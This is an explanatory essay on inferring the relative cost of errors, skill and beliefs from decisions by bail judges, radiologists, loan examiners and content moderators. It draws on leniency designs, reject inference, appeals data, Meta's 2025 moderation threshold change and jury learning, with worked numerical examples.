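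More worryingly for other studies, their data passed the usual informal checks for monotonicity, which test whether the radiologists who diagnose more do so in every recorded group of patients. B could easily pass while treating the wrong people within each group. Chan and colleagues see hints of a similar problem in bail, where lenient judges' extra releases lead to about as much extra crime as if they had been picked at random. The problem could also affect the thresholds that Kleinberg and colleagues estimated for groups of New York judges, because those thresholds depend on which extra defendants the stricter judges detained.

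Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill* explains that ranking some radiologists by skill takes few assumptions beyond random assignment. A radiologist who both diagnoses more patients and misses more cases than a colleague must be less skilled. Estimating c, the relative cost of errors, requires more assumptions. Chan and colleagues assume that the severity of patients' illness follows a bell curve, that patients above some threshold have pneumonia, and that each radiologist sees a noisy version of the severity. Skill is the correlation between what the radiologist sees and the true severity. The model uses each radiologist's diagnosis rate and miss rate to solve for two unknowns, skill and c.

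The average radiologist's correlation was 0.85, ranging from 0.76 at the 10th percentile to 0.93 at the 90th. On average, radiologists treated a miss as 6.71 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis, which makes c about 0.13. Their estimated values of c were fairly similar, with the middle 80% between about 0.11 and 0.15. Giving everyone the same skill would reduce the variation in diagnosis rates by 39% and in miss rates by 78%. Giving everyone the same c would reduce the variation in diagnosis rates by 29% and have no significant effect on the variation in miss rates.

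Confusing skill with values can do harm. Suppose a hospital tells B to be less cautious and diagnose only 60 patients, as A does. B can't tell which of the 120 suspicious patients are at lower risk, so diagnosing only half of them cuts unnecessary diagnoses from 84 to 42 but raises misses from 14 to 32. If each miss counts as 6.71 unnecessary diagnoses, the weighted total of errors rises from about 178 to 257. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, too, imposing a single threshold on all radiologists made outcomes worse overall.

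The estimate of c is less secure than the finding about skill because it depends on the bell curves and on the assumption that radiologists know how skilled they are. A radiologist who overrates their own skill will choose the wrong threshold, which will look like unusual values in the model. Chan and colleagues discuss a version of the model that can account for the same choices by assuming that everyone has the same costs and some people misjudge their own skill.

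Separating skill from caution is easier when researchers know the right answer in every case. *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* separates them for six examiners who classified ultrasound scans of a salivary gland. The two who were worst at telling malignant cases from benign ones were also the most willing to call a case malignant. Six examiners are too few to establish a general pattern, but the result would fit less skilled examiners calling more cases malignant to avoid missing a cancer.

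### Different thresholds by race

A judge might also have a different c for defendants of different races. With a lower c for black defendants, the judge would jail them at a lower level of risk, in effect treating the needless detention of a black person as less bad. One way to detect this, which goes back to the economist Gary Becker, is to compare outcomes. If the judge uses the same threshold for everybody, the riskiest people the judge releases should be about equally risky in each group.

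Courts can directly calculate the average failure rate of released defendants, but this average depends on how many low-risk people a group contains as well as on the judge's threshold. Suppose a judge detains everyone with a risk of 40% or more. Of 100 released white defendants, 80 have a 10% risk and 20 have a 35% risk, so the average is 15%. Of 100 released black defendants, 50 have a 10% risk and 50 have a 35% risk, so the average is 22.5%. Comparing these averages makes the judge seem more lenient towards black defendants, even though the judge uses the same threshold for both groups.

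Equal averages can also hide a difference in how a judge treats the two groups. Suppose another judge releases the same white defendants but detains black defendants whose risk is 30% or higher. This judge releases 60 black defendants, 40 with a 10% risk and 20 with a 25% risk. Their average risk is also 15%, although the judge would jail a black defendant with a 35% risk and release a white defendant with the same risk.

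Arnold and colleagues found that white defendants were more likely to be released than black defendants who would have behaved the same way. The averages in Rambachan and Ludwig's New York sample, if used as a test of bias, would suggest that judges favoured black defendants, because 13.5% of released white defendants failed to appear, compared with 16.7% of released black defendants.

That finding doesn't show that judges have different values of c for different defendants either. Suppose 80 of 100 white defendants have a 10% risk of missing court and 20 have a 60% risk, while 100 black defendants are split evenly between the two risk levels. Among defendants who would come to court, a judge who detains everyone with a risk of 40% or more releases 72 of the 80 white defendants (90%) and 45 of the 65 black defendants (69%). Arnold and colleagues deliberately measure such unequal treatment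 whatever its source, and people may reasonably object to it, but it can occur when the judge has the same c for everybody.

Marginal outcome tests come closer to Becker's idea. They compare outcomes by race among marginal defendants, whom only the lenient judges release. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018) did this for Miami and Philadelphia in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*. Marginal white defendants had higher rates of misconduct than marginal black defendants, which suggests that black defendants had to pose less risk to be released.

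Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2020) questioned this conclusion in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*. They argue that an unbiased judge can produce unequal outcomes at the margin if the judge also cares about things that the file omits. Suppose a judge has a c of 0.5 for single parents and 0.3 for everyone else, regardless of race. If half of the marginal white defendants but only a quarter of the marginal black defendants are single parents, the failure rates at the margin will be 40% for white defendants and 35% for black defendants, and the test would indicate bias against black defendants. To rule this out, researchers have to assume that only risk leads the judge to treat people with the same file differently.

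One can reply that this judge does release white defendants at a higher average risk, and that under the law, bail judges should consider risk, not parenthood. Whether that counts as racial bias depends partly on the statistics and partly on whether one thinks judges should make allowances for parents.

Marginal outcome tests also can't distinguish a low c from an exaggerated estimate of risk. A judge with a 1:1 ratio who doubles the odds for black defendants only will detain them once their true risk reaches one third, but will detain white defendants once it reaches one half. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang found suggestive evidence that such inaccurate stereotypes explained their results. If so, the judges may have weighed errors the same way for both groups but held false beliefs about risk. Differences in skill also complicate these tests because they can violate monotonicity, in which case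 the extra people whom lenient judges release are not all borderline cases.

Another approach, using Rambachan's bounds, doesn't need monotonicity. A researcher can calculate the range for c separately for each race. If the range were 0.35 to 0.50 for white defendants and 0.20 to 0.30 for black defendants, no single c would fit both, and a judge with accurate beliefs would have to use different thresholds. In New York, 24% of the judges failed Rambachan's test whether or not c was allowed to vary by race. Racial differences in c are therefore not enough to explain those judges' decisions, although some of the judges may also have used a different c for each race.

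### What behaviour alone can't reveal

All these methods assume something about how the decision maker thinks. In *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. They describe a person as a combination of preferences and a planner, the process that turns preferences into actions. Even an observer who knew what the person would do in every situation, which is unrealistic, could not work out the preferences without such an assumption.

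An observer couldn't tell error costs apart from skill and mistaken belief by watching behaviour, because many combinations of them lead to the same behaviour. A judge who jails everyone with a true risk of at least one third could have accurate beliefs and consider a wrongful release twice as bad as a wrongful jailing. The judge could also consider the two errors equally bad but believe everyone's odds are double their true value. Another possibility is that the judge wants to make the worst possible decisions but is so incompetent that every attempt fails. Or the judge could have no opinion about errors and just want to perform these particular actions.

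Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation that fits doesn't rule out the last two, absurd as they sound. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the preferences and the planner. Such a program for the true explanation could be used to calculate what the judge does in every case. With a few more lines, we could define a new preference for doing exactly that, along with a planner that always follows this preference. The new explanation fits just as well and is at most a few lines longer than the true one. The explanation with an incompetent judge is equally short, since it takes only one line to reverse the preferences and another to make the planner choose the worst option. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a true account of a human being, with all the usual biases, is probably much more complicated than these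 two explanations, so choosing the simplest one could favour the wrong answer.

More ordinary explanations are also hard to separate. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) studied a statistical model of choices with uncertain outcomes. Realistic amounts of data gave a clear estimate of how closely a decision maker followed expected utility, but little information about beliefs and values separately, because a change in one could compensate for a change in the other. Adding choices with known probabilities narrowed the estimates by less than 1%, although in theory it should reveal the values.

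The methods in this section avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's result by adding assumptions and evidence beyond behaviour. Assuming that a mistake is worse than the correct decision in the same situation rules out the judge who is trying to fail. An exclusion restriction stops c from changing freely from one case to the next, which rules out the judge who just wants to perform a particular list of actions. Court outcomes and random assignment provide evidence about the true risks, so researchers can check some of the judge's beliefs instead of guessing them. Researchers can rule out the judge who doubles everyone's odds only by assuming that beliefs are accurate on the whole.

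An exclusion restriction also determines which of a judge's habits count as values and which as errors. Six of the 25 judges failed Rambachan's test when c could depend only on race, and five failed when it could also depend on age. The judge who failed only the first test may have misjudged how risky young people are, or may have known the risks and thought jail was worse for the young. The judge's decisions fit both explanations, so a researcher who rules out the second needs other grounds, such as what the law allows.

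## How the problem changes for loans and content moderation

A bank's error costs look easier to recover than a judge's, because the bank keeps accounts. Suppose a loan earns the bank 100 if the borrower repays and loses it 900 if the borrower defaults, while refusing the loan earns nothing. With a chance of default p, lending earns

(1 − p) × 100 − p × 900

on average, which is zero when p is 0.1. A bank that cares only about money therefore refuses anyone whose chance of default is at least 0.1. A false positive (refusing someone who would have repaid) costs it 100 and a false negative costs it 900, so its cost share c is 100 / 1,000 and its cost ratio is 1:9.

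Unlike a judge, a bank can change this ratio by changing its interest rate. If it charges enough to earn 300 on a good loan, c rises to 300 / 1,200, or 0.25, and the bank can lend to riskier people. In the data behind *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), the lender sets a profit target for each loan. Anyone inferring c from a lender's approvals would need to know what it planned to charge.

The bank's accounts also leave out the borrower's gains and losses. Suppose that refusing an applicant who would have repaid the loan costs that applicant 200, perhaps because they can't fix the car they drive to work, and that a default costs the borrower 300 in fees and damaged credit. Counting both the bank's and the borrower's losses, a false positive costs 300 and a false negative 1,200, so c is 0.2. If 1,000 applicants each have a 15% risk of default, lending to them would lose the bank 50,000,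 so it refuses them all, although the borrowers would have gained a total of 125,000.

Counting the borrower's gains and losses can also weaken the case for lending. If a loan is so expensive that even people who repay it end up 40 worse off, a false positive costs only 60, and c falls to about 0.05, half the bank's figure. Economists don't know whether people who repay high-cost loans typically end up better or worse off.

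### What a loan officer's bonus rewards

Loan officers also have their own error costs. Suppose an officer gets a bonus of 5 for each loan and loses 15 if the borrower defaults within a few months. Refusing a good applicant costs the officer 5, and approving an early defaulter costs 10, so the officer's c is 1/3. If the bank's c is 0.1, an officer with perfect risk forecasts will approve many applicants whom the bank would want to refuse. The officer and the bank also count different events as errors, because the bonus depends on early default and the bank's profit depends on everything the borrower pays.

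*Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem at a British lender that makes loans of £200 to £2,000 at interest rates averaging about 600%. Its examiners earned a bonus that rose with the number of loans they issued and fell with the number in default within the first few months. Most of the lender's profit came later, when borrowers in good standing topped up their loans. The lender did not reward examiners for this later profit, and it would have struggled to do so because 62% of examiners left within six months.

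The lender's branches assigned first-time applicants to examiners by blind rotation, though immigrants went only to examiners of the same background. This allowed the researchers to use a leniency design, with 45,507 applications and 254 examiners. The most lenient examiner's applicants were 36 percentage points more likely to get a loan than the strictest examiner's.

Marginal applicants, who got a loan only because they saw a lenient examiner, defaulted on 44.7% of their first loans, compared with 35.0% for all borrowers. An observer who treated default as the error to avoid and assumed that the examiners judged risk accurately would put c at about 0.45. That value would describe the examiners' tradeoff under their bonus scheme, not the lender's. Before the cost of making and servicing loans, marginal applicants brought in £333 each, more than the £267 average, so refusing the typical marginal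 applicant was a mistake by the lender's own measure of profit.

The mistake was larger for some groups. Marginal immigrant applicants brought in £570 more than marginal native-born ones, and marginal older applicants £348 more than younger ones. Early default rates didn't differ significantly between these groups. Dobbie and colleagues conclude that examiners held everyone to the same standard of early default, which was harder on people with irregular incomes, who may miss a payment early on but remain profitable customers. On this account, the disparity arose because examiners judged applicants on early default instead of profitability, not because they were prejudiced against immigrants or held false beliefs about them.

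The evidence for a single threshold is rather weak. Marginal older applicants defaulted 14 percentage points less often than younger ones, with a margin of error of about 20 points, so a sizeable difference could be real. The paper calls the examiners' decisions "strikingly consistent" with minimising early default, but an algorithm would have reduced defaults by more. The second most lenient group of examiners refused 8.5 points more applicants than the most lenient group, which lowered the default rate by 2.3 points. Refusing the same number using an algorithm's predictions would have lowered it by 4.8 points. The examiners' decisions differ much more clearly from those that would maximise profit. Their extra refusals lowered profit by £29 per applicant, a worse result than refusing people at random, while refusing people by predicted profit would have raised it by £38.

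A model trained on these examiners' decisions would learn the bonus scheme's incentives along with their skill, and so would a model trained on early default. Neither dataset would show that the lender wanted something else.

Loan officers can also have a lower c for one group, and an experiment in Chile tried to distinguish this from a mistaken belief about repayment. Montoya, Parrado and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned loan requests to men and women, who submitted them to loan officers at banks. Officers were 18.3% less likely to approve women's requests. The researchers told some randomly chosen officers that women repay more often than men. If the gap came from a false belief about repayment, this information should have narrowed it, but the officers who were biased against women discriminated more after hearing it. This suggests that the gap came from values, although the researchers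 suspect these officers were overconfident in their own judgment, in which case they may not have believed the statistics.

### Reject inference

The British study could compare examiners because they had discretion. Many lenders instead use a scorecard, a model that gives each application a score, and refuse everyone below a fixed cutoff, so no lenient officer approves any of those applicants. These lenders have long used reject inference, in which they estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid and add the estimates to the training data.

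The simplest version marks every refused applicant as a defaulter. Another uses a model trained on approved borrowers to predict each refused applicant's risk of default, and marks those above a cutoff as defaulters. A third, called parceling, raises the predicted default rates before marking anyone as a defaulter, because refused applicants may be more likely to default than their recorded data suggest.

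None of these methods adds an observed outcome. Suppose a model trained on approved borrowers predicts that 20% of 1,000 refused applicants would default. If the lender marks 200 of them as defaulters, adds all 1,000 to the data and retrains, the new model will predict a default rate of about 20% for them because it was trained on those labels. If the lender suspects that they are 50% riskier than predicted and marks 300 instead, the new model will predict 30%, but the increase comes from the lender's suspicion.

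An additional fact about the applicants can supply real information if it meets two conditions. Suppose the lender records whether people apply after midnight but ignores this when deciding. Among approved borrowers, 20% of those who repaid and 60% of those who defaulted had applied after midnight. Among refused applicants, the figure is 40%. If the 20% and 60% also hold for refused applicants, the share d who would have defaulted satisfies

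0.2 × (1 − d) + 0.6 × d = 0.4

so d is 50%. Statisticians call such a fact a shadow variable. It has to predict the outcome, and it must have no influence on approval beyond its connection with the outcome and the other recorded facts. When it predicts the outcome only weakly, the method breaks down. If the two figures were 39% and 41%, the same 40% would still give d = 50%, but an error of one percentage point in it would move the answer to 0% or 100%.

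Bücker (2026) proves in *The price of a weak shadow variable* that a lender's own records will rarely contain a good shadow variable. A scorecard designed to predict default uses the recorded facts that help predict it, so those facts also affect who gets a loan. The facts it leaves out usually predict very little. The exception is a fact that predicts default in a way the scorecard can't represent, such as a U-shaped effect in a scorecard that allows only straight-line effects. If the scorecard can capture even part of a fact's effect, the fact's influence on approval, relative to how well it predicts default, is about the same as if the scorecard captured all of it.

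Bücker then re-examined a 2013 study he had co-written, which used 9,780 applications to a German bank. The bank approved 4,000 of them, and 169 of those borrowers defaulted. The study's shadow variable was how long applicants had lived at their address, which had no visible effect on approval but almost no connection with default either. The published estimate implied that the odds of approval were 939 times as high for someone who would repay as for an otherwise similar person who would default. Bücker finds that the data are consistent with anything from 1.6 to about 630,000 times. None of the 13 characteristics the bank recorded would have worked as a shadow variable, and neither would any of the six in 1.8 million applications to LendingClub from 2014.

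Lenders may also record refused applications differently from issued loans. Mansouri notes that LendingClub recorded the amount requested for rejected applications, but the amount recorded for issued loans may be lower because the credit department had reduced it. A model trained on both files could treat this discrepancy as a difference between the applicants themselves.

### Lenders that bought the missing outcomes

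A lender can lend to some of the applicants it would normally refuse and see whether they repay. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain and approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of those approved in the normal way.

Together with Monedo's usual approval rate of 20% to 40%, these figures imply that about 73% to 84% of refused applicants would have fallen behind. At a 30% approval rate, Monedo would refuse 70 of every 100 applicants, and about 16 of those would have repaid, whereas no court can calculate the equivalent number for the people it jails.

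The profit calculations assume a $375 loan at 17.33% interest, with half the money lost in a default. On those terms, a random approval loses about $80 on average, so the whole sample would have cost around $160,000. That is a modest sum for a lender, but two thirds of the borrowers end up with a debt they can't keep up with.

The random loans gave Kozodoi and colleagues an unusually fair test of reject inference. They scored models by AUROC, on which random guessing gets 0.5. A model trained only on approved borrowers scored 0.798. Marking all refused applicants as bad reduced this to 0.668, and most other methods changed it by less than 0.01. The researchers' own method, which labels only a selected part of the refused group, reached 0.817 and would have cut the share of bad loans among approved applicants from 23.9% to 22.1%. Banasik and Crook (2023), in *Reject Inference in Survival Analysis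 by Augmentation*, summarise less favourable earlier experience, in which giving extra weight to borderline borrowers didn't improve the ranking in standard models and made the right cutoff harder to find.

Reject inference can yield a small improvement even though it creates no information about outcomes, because refused applications add information about who applies that is missing from records of approved borrowers. Monedo also automated its approvals, so the recorded facts probably explained most refusals. In simulations where staff overruled the model for unrecorded reasons in more than 20% of cases, an older statistical correction designed for hidden information did better than the new method.

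The larger gains came from better testing. In one simulation, a test on previously approved borrowers predicted that about 1.4% of the loans a model approved would go bad, but the true figure was about 21%. Kozodoi and colleagues instead assign each refused applicant a random outcome, with the odds set by their existing score, then repeat this many times and average the results. At Monedo this reduced the typical error in the estimated AUROC from 0.123 to 0.011. They estimate that better testing would add $29.27 to the profit on an average loan by helping the lender choose its approval rate, while better training would add $2.97. The method depends on the existing scores being roughly right for refused applicants. The random loans at Monedo confirmed that they were, but a lender without such loans would have to assume it.

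Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) studied lenders that keep retraining on their own approvals. Approving some rejected applicants as an experiment looked like a mistake when judged by accuracy, but it improved the quality of the rejections. In their tests, approving 2% to 5% of rejected applicants was enough to show how serious the problem was, at almost no cost. A lender that judges its models by accuracy on approved loans would have no reason to run this experiment, even though it could reveal the models' flaws.

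### When the correct decision is itself a judgment

A content moderator can't run that experiment, because nothing that happens after a post goes up settles whether it broke a rule. Whether the post causes a fight or nobody minds it, the only way to check the moderator's decision is to ask more people if the post broke a rule.

Reviewers disagree, and this changes what a probability means. A 60% risk of default means that about 60 in 100 similar borrowers will default. A 60% chance that a post is hateful may mean that 60 in 100 reviewers would call it hateful. A platform with a 2:1 cost ratio has a threshold of 67%, but applying that threshold to a share of votes is a different policy from applying it to a chance of being wrong. If 40% of reviewers sincerely read the rule another way, collecting more votes won't bring the share closer to 0% or 100%.

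Standard tests use the majority's answer as the truth, which hides this disagreement. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) estimated each annotator's stable opinion, leaving out answers that the same person would change on another day, and tested models against those opinions. The AUROC of a toxic-comment detector fell from 0.95 to 0.73, so about half of its apparent advantage over guessing came from leaving dissenters out of the test. The wording of the question also affects the answers, since people find more violations when they are asked to describe a post's features than when they are asked to apply the rule.

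Moderation records are also incomplete, both for posts that are removed and for posts that stay up. When a platform removes a post, nobody sees the replies, complaints or harm that would have followed. When a post stays up and nobody reports it, usually no reviewer looks at it, so it has no label. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts break the rules, and user reports and automatic flags send 150 posts to reviewers, who correctly find 70 violations. The other 30 violations are among the 9,850 unreviewed posts, which look acceptable in the records. A model trained on the reviewed posts learns from what people tend to report. It will do badly on abuse in small private groups whose members all approve of it, and it may be too harsh on opinions that attract organised complaints.

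This gap is easier to fill than the one in bail. A platform can have reviewers check a random sample of unreported posts, and it can review removed posts again, without releasing or harming anybody. Meta estimates what it calls prevalence in roughly this way, by sampling views of content and having people label them. The main difficulty is that violations are rare. If 0.07% of views are of posts that break a particular rule, a random sample of 10,000 views will contain about seven such views.

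### What appeals reveal

Appeals are the most visible source of second opinions. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to tell users why their content was removed and to let them contest the removal. People who reported a post can also contest a decision to leave it up.

An appeal can expose a mistake a platform would otherwise never notice. In 2020, an automated system removed a Brazilian user's Instagram post about breast cancer symptoms because the photos showed nipples, although Instagram's rules allowed this to raise health awareness. Meta (then called Facebook) admitted the mistake and restored the post only after the Oversight Board, the body it set up to review such decisions, selected the case.

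However, the share of appeals that succeed can differ from the share of removals that were wrong. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 150 of them wrongly. If users appeal 40% of the wrongful removals and 10% of the rest, there will be 60 justified appeals and 85 unjustified ones. A perfect appeals team would reverse 41% of the decisions it reviewed, nearly three times the true error rate of 15%, and would miss 90 of the 150 mistakes. If the platform then trained a model on the results and treated every removal without an appeal as correct, the model would learn from those 90 posts to make the same mistakes.

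People who don't appeal aren't a random group. Some don't read the language of the form, some have lost their account, and some never learn that the platform acted, because it can show a post to fewer people without telling its author. Readers who would have liked to see a removed post don't know it existed. People harmed by a post that stays up can complain only if they have seen it, and they often haven't when others are sharing their address or private photos.

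### Meta's declared change of threshold

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would accept missing more violating posts in order to remove fewer posts by mistake. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that the company had removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes. Meta would now require much higher confidence before taking a post down. Its automated systems would focus on illegal content and severe violations such as terrorism and fraud, and the company would wait for someone to report lesser violations before acting on them. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, called this a trade-off and said that Meta would "catch less bad stuff".

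Meta announced the direction of its change in c, so this is a rare case where nobody has to infer it. Meta didn't publish the old or new thresholds, and they can't be worked out from the error figure. If 15% of removals are mistakes, the average removed post has an 85% chance of breaking a rule, but the threshold could still be 50% if most removed posts clearly break one.

Meta reported that its moderation mistakes in the United States fell by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Over the same period, the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, and that of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta called these increases small and attributed them partly to more people sharing such content. The rise in violent and graphic content was around 40%, though from a low level.

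Meta could have halved its mistaken removals by raising its threshold for removing posts, without getting better at telling good posts from bad ones. Suppose a platform makes 1,000 removals, 150 of them mistaken, and after raising its threshold makes 700, with 75 mistakes. It has wrongly removed 75 fewer posts and left up 225 more that broke the rules. That is an improvement only if a wrongful removal is more than three times as bad as a missed violation. Meta published no estimate of the number of missed violations, so outsiders can't do this calculation with the real figures.

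Two other changes make the before-and-after comparison harder. On the same day, Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct, so some posts that would have counted as missed violations in December were allowed in January. By waiting for reports of lesser violations, Meta also made its ordinary moderation records depend more on who complains. In its report for the third quarter of 2025, Meta said that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. Those figures are consistent with either a clear improvement on the previous year's error rate of "one or two in ten" or hardly any. They also rest on the judgment of Meta's reviewers under Meta's rules, since no other kind of evidence exists.

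### Choosing whose judgment to predict

If the right answer depends on whom the platform asks, somebody has to decide whom to ask. Usually this is an accident of which annotators a contractor hires, much as the threshold depended on the court roster in the earlier example of a model trained on three judges. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) proposes making the choice openly.

Their model learns to predict how each annotator would label a comment, using the comment's text, the annotator's past labels and facts such as gender, race and political views. The person running the system then specifies a jury, for example twelve people of whom six are women and four are Black. The system draws annotators who fit the description, predicts each one's label and combines the labels into a verdict. It repeats the draw many times and reports the typical result. It can also show which jurors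 dissented and which juries would have reached a different verdict.

Suppose 80% of the group that a comment insults would call it toxic, but only 30% of everyone else would. If a jury of 12 included three members of that group, an average of 5.1 jurors would vote for removal, and the comment would usually stay up. If it included six, the average would be 6.6, and the comment would usually come down. When Gordon, Lam and colleagues asked practitioners to design juries for their own purposes, the juries changed 14% of the decisions.

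The method makes the composition of the jury explicit, but the operator still has to choose how many votes a removal needs. If the rule is nine votes out of twelve, the comment would usually survive both juries. The vote requirement isn't a cost ratio, because each juror has already weighed the two errors in deciding how to vote. A lenient jury with a simple majority and a strict jury that needs nine votes could produce the same removals, and nobody could tell from the removals alone which values led to them.

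A predicted juror also may not represent anybody. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski et al., 2023) found that adding demographic facts to models of individual annotators did not significantly improve predictions of what they would find toxic. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig et al., 2023) had more success with a model that infers which group a text targets and predicts how members of that group would rate it. It could predict ratings from demographic facts and survey answers about online content. Orlikowski and colleagues' models were already given the identity of the annotator they were predicting, which left demographics little to add, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Both suggest caution about a jury defined only by race and gender, because people in the same group often disagree.

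Later work has applied the idea to language models. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of model: one that presents the range of reasonable answers, one that a user can steer towards a particular viewpoint, and one whose answers match the spread of opinion in a population. Jury learning is closest to the steerable kind, though the operator does the steering instead of the user.

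Community Notes, which X developed and Meta adopted in 2025 to replace its American fact-checkers, uses a different rule for combining judgments. It attaches a correction to a post only when raters who usually disagree both find the correction helpful. No operator picks a jury, but requiring this agreement is still a choice about which errors to accept. It protects authors from corrections that only one side supports, but it leaves many misleading posts uncorrected when people disagree about the facts.

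### Bail, loans and moderation compared

| | Bail | Loans | Moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an outcome exist? | Yes, for released defendants | Yes, for approved borrowers, and the lender can buy more | No, only further judgments |
| Are cases assigned at random? | Nearly, in courts such as New York's | At some lenders with human examiners, but not where a fixed cutoff decides | Platforms can arrange it, but outsiders rarely see the data |
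| Who bears a false positive? | The defendant and their family | The refused applicant, while the lender loses some profit | The author and the people who would have read the post |
| Who bears a false negative? | The court and any victims | The lender and the borrower who defaults | The people whom the post harms or misleads |

The methods for courts need both random assignment and an observed outcome, so they only partly transfer to other settings. Contraction worked at the British lender because its examiners took turns and the lender could see whether borrowers repaid. A platform could assign posts at random to strict and lenient reviewers and measure how much they disagree. But if the strict reviewer removes 50 more posts than the lenient one, no later event shows how many of those 50 should have been removed, so the comparison can't distinguish a skilled reviewer from a harsh one.

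Lenders have the best chance of measuring their mistakes and an obvious reason to do it, since false negatives cost them money. An experiment like Monedo's shows how many refused applicants would have repaid, but the lender would have to ask those applicants to find out how much the refusal harmed them.

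## Copying, inferring or stating the tradeoff

Every decision aid relies on some cost share c, even if its developers never discuss it. They can train a model to repeat past decisions, which copies whatever c those decisions contain. They can infer c from the decisions and look for a rule that performs better under it. Or they can ask somebody in charge to state a cost ratio before training begins.

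### Copying past decisions

Courts have some good reasons to want a machine that decides as judges do. Judges have seen thousands of defendants, have the legal authority to decide, and consider things that nobody wrote down. But a model trained to copy their decisions can lose those unwritten considerations. Suppose a judge sees defendants with a 40% risk of missing court, releases those who care for small children and detains the rest. If half of them are carers and the file doesn't mention children, the model can't distinguish the carers, so it will predict a 50% chance of detention for every defendant in the group. It can reflect an unwritten consideration only if something in the file correlates with it, such as the defendant's age.

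A judge's authority doesn't easily transfer to a prediction of what judges usually do. A defendant can ask a judge for reasons, and a higher court can reverse the decision. The prediction comes with no reasons, and its threshold may depend on how many cases each judge happened to hear.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compared bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city with a model that predicted their release decisions from the recorded facts. The less skilled judges did worse than the model, just as New York's judges did worse than the predicted judge. The more skilled judges did better than the model, so a model that copied them would have lost some of their useful knowledge.

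Developers can also use a judge's decision as an input to a model instead of as the thing to predict. *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending* (Barnes and Hyatt, 2012) describes the Philadelphia probation department's tool for forecasting new crimes. One version used the offender's current sentence as a sign of how dangerous the judge thought the person was. A harsh sentence may reflect the judge's values as well as the judge's estimate of risk, but a model trained on outcomes uses the sentence only as far as it helps to predict new crimes. The next version, which used just 12 predictors, left out the current sentence.

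### Inferring c and then deciding better

If people do badly by their own standards, we may prefer a better rule for the same c to a copy of their mistakes. This is one reason Laidlaw and Russell give for inferring c. The judge in the earlier example ignored age and detained everyone who had missed court before, which implies a c between 0.35 and 0.45. Defendants under 25 had a risk of 50% or 60%, depending on their record, and older ones 20% or 30%. For any c in that range, the best rule is therefore to detain the under-25s and release everyone else. With 100 defendants in each of the four groups, the results are as follows.

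| | Detained | Needless detentions | Missed court dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge, or a perfect copy | 200 | 110 | 70 |
| Best rule for the judge's c | 200 | 90 | 50 |

The new rule makes 20 fewer errors of each kind while jailing the same number of people. But it jails everybody under 25 and nobody older, and the judge may have ignored age because jailing people for being young seemed unfair. In that case, the rule overrides one of the judge's values as if it were a mistake. We can't tell from the decisions alone whether the judge ignored age by mistake or on principle, so somebody has to ask the judge or consult the law.

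Inference often gives a range for c instead of a single number, but a range can be enough to reject some policies. A policy's error costs are

c × (needless detentions) + (1 − c) × (missed court dates)

The difference between two policies' costs is linear in c, so a policy that has the lower cost at both ends of a range of c also has the lower cost everywhere in between. Suppose c is between 0.30 and 0.45, and a court is comparing its current practice with three alternatives.

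| Policy, per 1,000 defendants | Needless detentions | Missed court dates | Cost at c = 0.30 | Cost at c = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 100 | 120 | 114 | 111 |
| Policy A | 110 | 100 | 103 | 104.5 |
| Policy B | 150 | 90 | 108 | 117 |
| Policy C | 94 | 110 | 105.2 | 102.8 |

Policy A beats current practice and policy B at both ends of the range for c, so the court can rule out those two without a more precise value of c. Policies A and C do equally well when c is about 0.385. The court therefore only has to decide whether a missed court date is more than 1.6 times as bad as a needless detention. If it is, policy A is better. People may find that question easier than coming up with a ratio themselves.

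The method also works for several judges with different values, if the court uses a range wide enough to include all their values. For individual defendants, a range of 0.30 to 0.45 means releasing anyone whose risk is below 30%, detaining anyone above 45%, and having a person decide the rest. But a wider range rules out fewer policies and leaves more cases for people to decide.

In *The Delegation Blind Spot*, Gupta (2026) applied a similar rule to product decisions, choosing an option only if the whole range favoured it. Language models made purchases for invented customers, but in nine comparisons these purchases never settled which improvement the customers would value. When the models reported each customer's main preference, those reports settled three of the nine. The models could report the preference perfectly because it was written in their instructions, but real people may not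 report their own preferences as accurately.

### Automating only the extreme cases

Rambachan simulated a similar division of labour with the New York judges who had failed the test for misjudging risk. The algorithm's threshold varied with the cost ratio. It decided every case in one version, while in the other it decided only the cases with very low or very high predicted risk, where these judges had made their mistakes, and left the rest to the judges.

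Because some outcomes are missing, the total cost of errors is uncertain under any of these arrangements, so Rambachan compared their worst cases. Letting the algorithm decide only the extreme cases never made the worst case worse than with the judges alone, at any cost ratio, and made it 20% better at some. Full automation also improved the worst case at most ratios, but between 0.3:1 and 0.8:1 (a c between about 0.23 and 0.44) it either made no improvement or made it worse. At some ratios, full automation made the worst case as much as 25% worse.

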